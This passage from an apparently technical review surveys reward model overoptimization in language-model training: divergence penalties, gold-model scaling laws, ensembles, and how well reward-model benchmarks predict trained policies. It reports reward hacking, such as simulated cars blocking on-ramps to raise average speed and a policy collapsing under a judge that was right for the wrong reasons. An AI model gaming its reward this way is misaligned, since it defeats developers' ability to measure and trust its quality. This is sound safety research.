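For the evaluator with the rare flaw, the guarantee disappears before the true gain does. For the noisy evaluator, the guarantee is far too conservative, since it stops being positive at n = 13 even though quality would keep rising indefinitely. The theorem must cover the most harmful errors compatible with the correlation, and a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with much worse errors than random noise. A higher correlation therefore increases how far a developer can safely optimize away from the base policy.

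The theorem also suggests penalizing chi-squared divergence during training instead of the usual KL divergence. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, whereas chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example, the new policy raised the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The KL divergence for this change is 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Huang and colleagues also use chi-squared divergence to modify best-of-n. Their method chooses at random among answers that score above a cutoff, favoring those with higher scores, and they prove that its guarantee does not get worse as n increases.

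Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five simulated tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with the true reward in ordinary traffic. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that vehicles already on the highway could drive fast, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. With a chi-squared penalty, it rose to −1,150 instead.

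Another task was to train a language model on a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward. The original policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty instead raised it to 16.81, and training with the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence that the chi-squared penalty is better. Both penalty results also use the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess.

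Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping optimization before any true reward within a given angle of the proxy could fall. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Penalties of this kind are harder to apply to agents that take many steps. A small change in each action can lead an agent into situations that the base policy almost never encounters. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting the change in individual actions gives no general guarantee in such tasks. Their theorem requires a limit on the change in the agent's situations and actions over the whole task. They can only estimate this change with an additional neural network.

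The theorem also needs the true correlation under the base policy, but a developer has only an estimate from a sample. In the rare-flaw model, a sample of 500 outputs will usually contain no flawed one. The developer would then calculate *r* = 1, which makes the penalty zero and appears to permit unlimited optimization. The true value, 0.97, would have given the developer reason to avoid best-of-1,000. The two values differ only because of flawed outputs, which are too rare to appear in most rated samples but can still be selected by best-of-1,000.

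## How true quality changes as the proxy score rises

Because guarantees derived from a correlation must allow for the worst case, researchers also measure the effect of optimization directly. They optimize outputs for the proxy score in small steps, rate the results with a measure they trust more, and plot this second score, called the gold score, against the distance from the original policy. Overoptimization occurs when the gold score falls while the proxy score is still rising.

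*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early curve that uses human judgments as the measure of true quality. Researchers optimized policies to different degrees against one reward model, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores correlated negatively with the labelers' preferences.

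Every point on such a curve requires many human comparisons, and neighboring points differ little. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided collecting these comparisons by using a large reward model in place of people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had earlier used a sentiment classifier as a "mock labeler" in a similar way.

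### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the answer that this "gold" model scored higher counted as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. The training data included which answer was preferred, but not the scores.

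They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way. They set the original policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

Averaged over many questions, the gold score follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls, but on a single question it jumps around. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34.

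### The shape of the curve

For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated from n alone. Selection makes an output n*u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as probable, where *u* is again the share of outputs that score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, for which ln *u* averages −1/n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This assumes that no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, however large n is.

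With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that these formulas fit the gold score *R*:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted α and β separately for each method. In the model with bell-curve noise, β would be 0 and quality would keep rising roughly in proportion to *d*. A positive β therefore measures harm that such noise can't explain. They attribute this harm mainly to extremal Goodhart.

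The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. The peak is at a distance of *d* = α/(2β) and has a gold score of α²/(4β). Halving β doubles both the distance and the height of the peak. The gold score returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The last column of the table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
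|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak in this example lies at a KL divergence of 6.25, or n ≈ 1,400. The decline after the peak is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-60,000 still achieves 93 percent of the highest gain, and losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion samples. A developer who overshoots a peak like this one mostly wastes computing power. Reinforcement learning has no similar limit on divergence, which keeps growing as training continues. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

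The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they later ran best-of-60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so it can't be right near that point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in *d*, the form used for best-of-n, had a similar error. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall in true quality than for the exact equation.

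KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. A policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and all of them add to the divergence. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, leaving the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

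Newer work confirms that best-of-n raises reward efficiently for a given KL divergence. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the largest possible reward gain at each KL divergence. If the reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√(2KL), which matches the older rule that rewards grow with √KL. For other distributions the formula is different, but developers can estimate the limit before any training from about a thousand samples per prompt. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the limit for n up to 10,000, while PPO and two other training methods stayed well below it. These tests measured the same reward that the methods optimized, so they don't show whether the outputs improved.

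### Proxy size and preference data

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size. Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but the two peaked at almost the same divergence.

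More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the error on test comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

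Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule for the height of the peak. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a policy with 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, tried best-of-n up to n = 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. The peak rose linearly with √(ln *M*), which explained 97 to 99 percent of its variation with noise-free labels. The peak therefore rises very slowly, since √(ln *M*) increases by only 40 percent when *M* increases 500-fold.

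Their theory gives an upper limit for the gain in quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the KL divergence, and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and in the model they give no information about any others. Even a policy that knew the quality of those answers perfectly could only pick the best one that suits the prompt, and the best of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with the number of draws. Once *K* exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimization can't raise the limit. For best-of-n, ten times as much data therefore justifies at most about ten times as large an n.

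The experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted about as well as √(ln *M*), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement attributed to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. They also located each peak with the gold model, which a developer doesn't have.

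Fresh data may help more than additional data of the same kind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate the effect of splitting reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages and training a new proxy on new labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is β*d* ln *k* higher than with a single stage. They did not test this prediction.

They also suspected, in a point that bears directly on premise 3, that two proxies with the same error on test comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whether their accuracy came from size or from data. The gold scores from best-of-1,000 weakly supported this. Agreement on ordinary outputs may therefore help predict which reward models will hold up better under optimization, when the models belong to the same family and were trained on labels from the same source.

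### Reward models with equal accuracy

Even within one family, equally accurate reward models can favor different outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, each with a different random seed. They then made five reward models from each version, again varying the seed but using the same human preferences. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different initial training runs disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. Each reward model favored summaries partly because of its own errors, so other reward models gave the summaries it selected markedly lower scores.

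If reward models make different errors, a developer can combine several of them into an *ensemble*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models all give answer A a score of 1, while four give answer B a 0 and the fifth gives it an 8. B has the higher mean, 1.6 to 1, but A scores higher under the other two methods.

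In best-of-12,500 sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over the average single proxy. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people, the improvement was about 75 percent. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization with or without the reversed labels, but the mean did when labels were reversed. With PPO, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, and that larger penalty noticeably lowered the final gold score.

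Using human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped less than these results suggested. In best-of-n on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3 percent for ensembles whose members differed only in the last stage of training, and 90 percent for ensembles whose members came from separate initial training runs. Neither kind of ensemble prevented errors that all its members shared. For example, about 8 percent of answers in the preference data were in list form, but when the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share rose to roughly 50 percent, both with the ensemble and with three of its members individually.

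Later theory explains the limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the ensemble members' errors are independent and average zero, the policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy that the gold score would produce. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. If the members share a bias, the trained policy approaches the one that the biased score would produce. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, add that nobody can detect a shared error from the ensemble's own scores. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look just as they would if long answers really were better. Penalizing disagreement among the members doesn't correct this error, because the error creates no disagreement.

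### How far to trust a gold model

A gold model can score more answers than any research group could pay people to rate. Coste and colleagues generated and scored 12.5 million answers, 12,500 for each of 1,000 prompts, in about 700 hours of graphics processor time.

But a gold model also makes mistakes. For the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". This counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their design captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, not the mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want.

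Overoptimization looks milder than it is when the proxy and the gold model share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this by using two judges. One was a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and the other was Google's PaLM 2, which they prompted to compare answers and had not trained on those data. They found more overoptimization in reinforcement learning when PaLM 2 was the judge. A gold model trained separately from the proxies is therefore a better check, although in the usual design the proxies still learn from its labels and can pick up its mistakes.

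The choice of gold model can reverse a result. Afrin and Shihab compared two possible gold models from different families. The two models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on the open-ended prompts, outputs that improved according to one model would tend to get worse according to the other.

The study with human labelers found the same rise and fall, so the general shape is not an artifact of the gold model. The position of the peak is much less certain, because it depends on the proxy, the data and the optimization method. The peak would also appear too late if the gold model shared the proxy's errors. So a developer can't take a safe value of n from a published curve.

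On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can measure true quality without relying on a fallible gold model. Afrin and Shihab selected among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, using the average score of five evaluators. The selected answer was correct for 10 percent of the problems, although 37 percent had at least one correct answer among the 32. The small model that wrote the answers was right about 3 percent of the time, so selection achieved roughly a fifth of the possible improvement over a random pick. Using all five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct selections by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and no other weighting was clearly better than the plain mean. With so few correct answers to find and at most 32 answers to choose from, the experiment gives little information about where stronger selection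 would start to do harm.

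## Do reward model benchmarks predict the quality of the trained model?

Developers can rarely train a policy with every reward model they are considering. Most instead compare the reward models' accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, and assume that the more accurate one will produce the better policy. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring the accuracy of several reward models, optimizing the same starting policy against each, and checking whether the more accurate reward models led to better policies.

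These studies also report a correlation, but each data point is a reward model with its own optimized policy. The studies below that used reinforcement learning or human votes each compared at most 17 reward models, so they share the weaknesses of comparisons between translation systems, including sensitivity to outliers and range restriction.

### Reward models with reversed labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which made 90 combinations. They measured a proxy's accuracy as the share of RewardBench's answer pairs that it ranked in the same order as the gold model.

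They optimized the Llama model against each proxy with best-of-1,280, and separately with PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome as

(gold score after optimizing for the proxy − starting score) / (gold score after optimizing for the gold model − starting score)

If optimizing for the gold model raises the gold score by 2 points and optimizing for the proxy raises it by 1.5, the outcome is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this an estimate of the policy's "regret", which is confusing because a higher value means a better policy. A positive correlation between accuracy and this value therefore means that more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies.

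| Correlation of accuracy with the outcome | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The correlation is moderate, although the paper calls it weak. Converted to pairwise accuracy, Kendall's coefficient means that the more accurate of two reward models led to the better policy about 83 percent of the time with best-of-n and 73 percent with PPO. Accuracy was less reliable for picking the single best reward model. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate of the nine proxy reward models, found the rank of its policy, and averaged one divided by that rank. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. It would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and about 0.31 for a proxy picked at random.

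Proxies with similar accuracies sometimes led to quite different results. If their errors were normally distributed noise, accuracy alone would determine the outcome, but Wen and colleagues found outliers. The gold score hardly fell as n grew when the gold standard was the reward model trained on unaltered labels. With the reward model trained with 15 percent of the labels reversed as the gold standard, the score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. They suspect that forms of Goodhart's law other than the regressional one explain the difference.

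The PPO figures in the table are less certain than they look. Wen and colleagues later repeated PPO with the same reward models and several KL penalties. With no penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment, which also used no penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, it was 0.67. The two correlations without a penalty differ by about as much as the correlations for PPO and best-of-n, so the experiment is weak evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

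The ten reward models also differed only in the amount of label noise, whereas public reward models differ in many ways. In a smaller best-of-n test, Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of data used to train the reward models. The correlation was much lower than among reward models of different sizes, possibly because the accuracies were so close together.

### Which answers the benchmark contains

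How well accuracy predicts the trained model's quality also depends on the answers used to measure it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 benchmark designs on 14 public reward models. They used mathematics problems because a correct final answer is a gold standard that doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

They wanted the benchmark to predict a number they call γ, the degree of overoptimization. To calculate it, they sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and fitted two best-of-n curves of the kind used in gold-model experiments. Let *x* be the square root of the KL divergence, *f*(*x*) the improvement when the gold standard itself selects the answers, and *g*(*x*) the improvement, again by the gold standard, when the tested reward model selects them. Then

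γ = ∫₀ᵏ |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| d*x* / ∫₀ᵏ *f*(*x*) d*x*

where *k* is the largest distance tested. A reward model that selects as well as the gold standard has a γ of 0, and one that selects no better than chance has a γ of about 1.

Despite its name, γ doesn't show whether quality falls under strong optimization. Suppose *f*(*x*) = *x* and *k* = 2. One reward model has *g*(*x*) = 0.6*x*, so it always achieves 60 percent of the possible improvement. Another has *g*(*x*) = *x*(1 − 0.3*x*), which almost matches the gold standard at first, peaks near *x* = 1.7 and then declines. Both have a γ of 0.4, although quality eventually falls only with the second. In practice, γ is close to one minus Landesberg's recovery, averaged over many values of n. Kim and colleagues found that γ strongly predicts the accuracy of best-of-64 on the same problems, as expected, since the two measure nearly the same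 thing.

Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scored answers, so the researchers looked for a benchmark that needs fewer and still predicts γ. The table gives the results for seven of their designs, with the correctness of the final answer as the gold standard. *r*² is the square of the Pearson correlation, which is the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score accounts for. The two policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a specialist in mathematics, and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

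| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | *r*², specialist policy | *r*², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 written by a person | 1 from GPT-4 without preference training | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without preference training | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | Average of 9 pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a mix of models | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
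| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from a mix of models | All pairs must be right | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 from a mix of models | 3 from a mix of models | All pairs must be right | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 from a mix of models | 3 from a mix of models | Average of 9 pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first design, used in RewardBench's mathematics section, accounts for almost none of the variation in γ. A main reason is that a reward model can find the correct answer by choosing the shorter one. The human solutions average 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and skip many steps, while GPT-4's wrong answers are wordy. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1 percent on this design, but only 20.2 percent after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in longer, step-by-step form. When it selected among 64 answers from the specialist policy, 26.2 percent of its choices were correct. A Qwen reward model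 for mathematics scored only 66.4 percent on the first design, but 52.8 percent of its choices in best-of-64 were correct, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have picked the worse model.

The third design imitates RM-Bench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model can recognize the better answer regardless of style. GPT-4o writes one correct and one wrong answer, each in three versions that are concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. All three wrong versions contain much the same mistake, so the test covers few kinds of error. Wrong answers from a mix of models differed in meaning almost five times as much as these three versions did. Taking all the wrong answers from any single model also lowered *r*², which for the specialist policy fell from 0.82 with the mix to between 0.50 and 0.75.

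Including several wrong answers per problem makes the test more like best-of-n. Under the strict scoring rule, a reward model fails a problem if it ranks even one wrong answer above a correct one. However, *r*² exceeded 0.9 only for the specialist policy, and each *r*² value was computed from 14 reward models.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison for code and safety with nine reward models and best-of-16. Their design, with three correct and three wrong answers from different models, predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench in both areas. In safety, RM-Bench scores correlated strongly and negatively with the results. The safety results are less reliable than those for mathematics because an AI judge decided whether the policy had been right to refuse or comply, and Kim and colleagues consider its verdicts unstable.

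Wen and colleagues also raised the number of answers per prompt from two to five, which increased the Spearman correlation only from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Most other measures computed on the five answers, including the average Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations within a prompt, were about as predictive as accuracy. Calibration, meaning how well a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, had almost no predictive value.

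The quality of the answers mattered more. The most useful pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, which pushed the policy further. This fits the theory that errors among the top-ranked outputs matter more as optimization gets stronger. Sampling the benchmark's answers from the policy itself produced the highest correlation for PPO, 0.65, but for best-of-n, answers from three other models gave higher correlations than the policy's 0.64.

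The prompts should also resemble those people will give the policy. In best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. PPO did not show this pattern. Its correlation between accuracy and outcome on mathematics was just 0.15, perhaps because PPO trains one policy on all prompts together, so progress on one kind affects the others.

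### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

The designs that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. Kim and colleagues report that a design with an *r*² close to 0.9 for γ reached 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83. They compare this to Goodhart's law, since a benchmark tuned to match γ loses some of its value for another purpose. The results differ because γ comes from best-of-n, where only the top answer counts, and the strict scoring rule matches that. PPO learns from the rewards of all the answers it samples, so a reward model that misplaces one answer in ten can still be a useful guide, and the average over all pairs suits PPO better.

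But the evidence for this difference is thin. For the specialist policy, Kim and colleagues ran PPO with only ten reward models, and the trained policies solved between 26.0 and 30.2 percent of 500 problems. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the policies could easily have ranked differently by chance. Ten reward models are also too few to reliably distinguish a value of 0.74 from one of 0.83.

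For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. The researchers deliberately took the answers from a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger policies answered so many prompts correctly in most of their 16 attempts that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation might therefore be lower for developers who work with strong policies.

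They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the same family, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
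| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they hardly improved the policy with PPO. Two reward models isolate the effect of the starting model well, because both were trained for one pass on the same data with the same learning rate. The one that started from the policy itself scored 67.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy's score to 60.4. The one that started from Llama Instruct scored 72.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy's score to 54.5.

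The nine reward models in the first row differed by as much as 19 points on the benchmark, but their results after PPO were almost the same. A very low score was a useful warning, since training with the worst reward model made the policy much worse than it was before. The correlation between the benchmark and the PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72 across all 17 reward models but 0.21 without the worst one. Leaving out that model lowers the benchmark's correlation with the best-of-16 results only from 0.92 to 0.87.

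Using another benchmark would not have helped, because across these 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench. The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score was one of the three built from Llama Instruct.

It is still unclear why model family matters so much in PPO. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they started from. But the Llama-based reward models chose well among the policy's ordinary answers, so their problem appeared only when the policy learned from their scores. They may misjudge the new answers the policy produces as it trains, as premise 3 allows. They may also give the policy's answers rewards too similar to learn from quickly, since Razin and colleagues showed that reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model.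 Measuring true quality and reward variance during training could help separate these explanations.

Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who train with PPO copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from a base model in the same family as their policy, rather than download the reward model itself. They report the best checkpoint of each training run, so a policy that improved and later got worse would still score well.

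### Policies that people compared

All the tests so far measured true quality with a reward model, an answer key or other automatic tests. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human preferences between answers from 20 language models, and the other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. LMArena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, published the detailed results in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

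The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each of nine reward models picked its preferred answers, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable without further scoring. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine trained models and three unaltered Llama models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

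The best policy scored 1,216 on the Arena's scale and the model before training scored 1,178, so people would prefer the policy to the starting model about 55 percent of the time. Four of the nine reward models led to policies that scored slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

Accuracy on the human preferences predicted these scores better than any other measure in that part of the benchmark, while Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value. In PPE, these two coefficients are system-level measures of how well a reward model ranks the 20 language models, whereas accuracy measures how often it orders a single pair of answers correctly. Calculated from the published tables for difficult prompts, the correlation with the Arena scores is 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for the Spearman coefficient. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B,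 for example, ranked the 20 language models almost as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but ordered only 56.6 percent of the answer pairs correctly. A rule that simply prefers the longer answer got 59.8 percent right. The policy trained with this reward model scored 1,173, slightly below the starting model.

A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kind of prompt predicted the Arena scores better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests this is because the policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training. This is plausible, but the experiment gave the policies little chance to do so. The reward models scored only 16 answers per prompt, all generated by the starting model before training began. The test therefore resembles mild best-of-n selection more than a long run of reinforcement learning.

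With nine reward models, the correlation of 0.71 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The votes already give reliable scores for the nine policies, so more votes could not narrow this interval much. Narrowing it would take more reward models, each with its own training run.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

When an AI judge explains its verdicts, researchers can check the explanations too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks: RewardBench 2, the human-preference part of PPE, and HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written comments.

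| Benchmark | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B spurious correctness | Qwen3-14B spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The researchers used PPO to train a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. The policy received +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed answer from another model, and −1 otherwise. The average reward rose steadily with both judges. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy also kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general conversation, but its average score on the same tests collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge.

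Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to *spurious correctness*, the share of a judge's correct verdicts for which it gives the wrong reason. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation and asks for comfort. One answer is kind and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold. If a judge prefers the kind answer because of its bullet points, its verdict still counts as correct on an accuracy test. But the same judge may prefer a cold answer with bullet points to a kind one without them. Once training has made bullet points common, that mistake matters much more than it did on the benchmark.

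The reward used only the judge's verdicts, so a bad explanation could not harm the policy directly. But it could show which other answers the judge would misjudge. The judge's explanations might therefore predict the outcome of training when its accuracy does not.

A comparison of two judges can't show that their reasons caused the difference in results. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which was an advantage in the RewardBench 2 experiments. RRM-32B may have had a bias that an analysis of its explanations would not identify as the cause, or its training run may have gone badly by chance. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need several runs per judge, and judges that differ in little besides their reasons.

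Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two ways. One method rewarded every correct verdict, and the other rewarded only correct verdicts with an acceptable reason. The second method lowered spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. Policies trained with its judges also had higher average test scores, 59.7 against 57.6 for the smaller judge and 61.7 against 59.4 for the larger one. This is better evidence than the first comparison, because the two judges of each size started from the same model. But the second method also made the larger judge more accurate on two of the three benchmarks, so the quality of its reasons was not the only difference.

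The researchers also calculated a *fidelity score*, the share of all pairs for which a judge gives both the correct verdict and an acceptable reason. Its correlation with the average test scores of the trained policies was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. The collapsed policy probably accounts for much of this gap. Correlations calculated from the paper's full results for six policies trained with other judges are 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The fidelity score is still the better predictor on each benchmark, but accuracy is no longer a poor one. The six also include a counterexample. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with it scored 59.4, slightly more than the 59.1 with the original judge.

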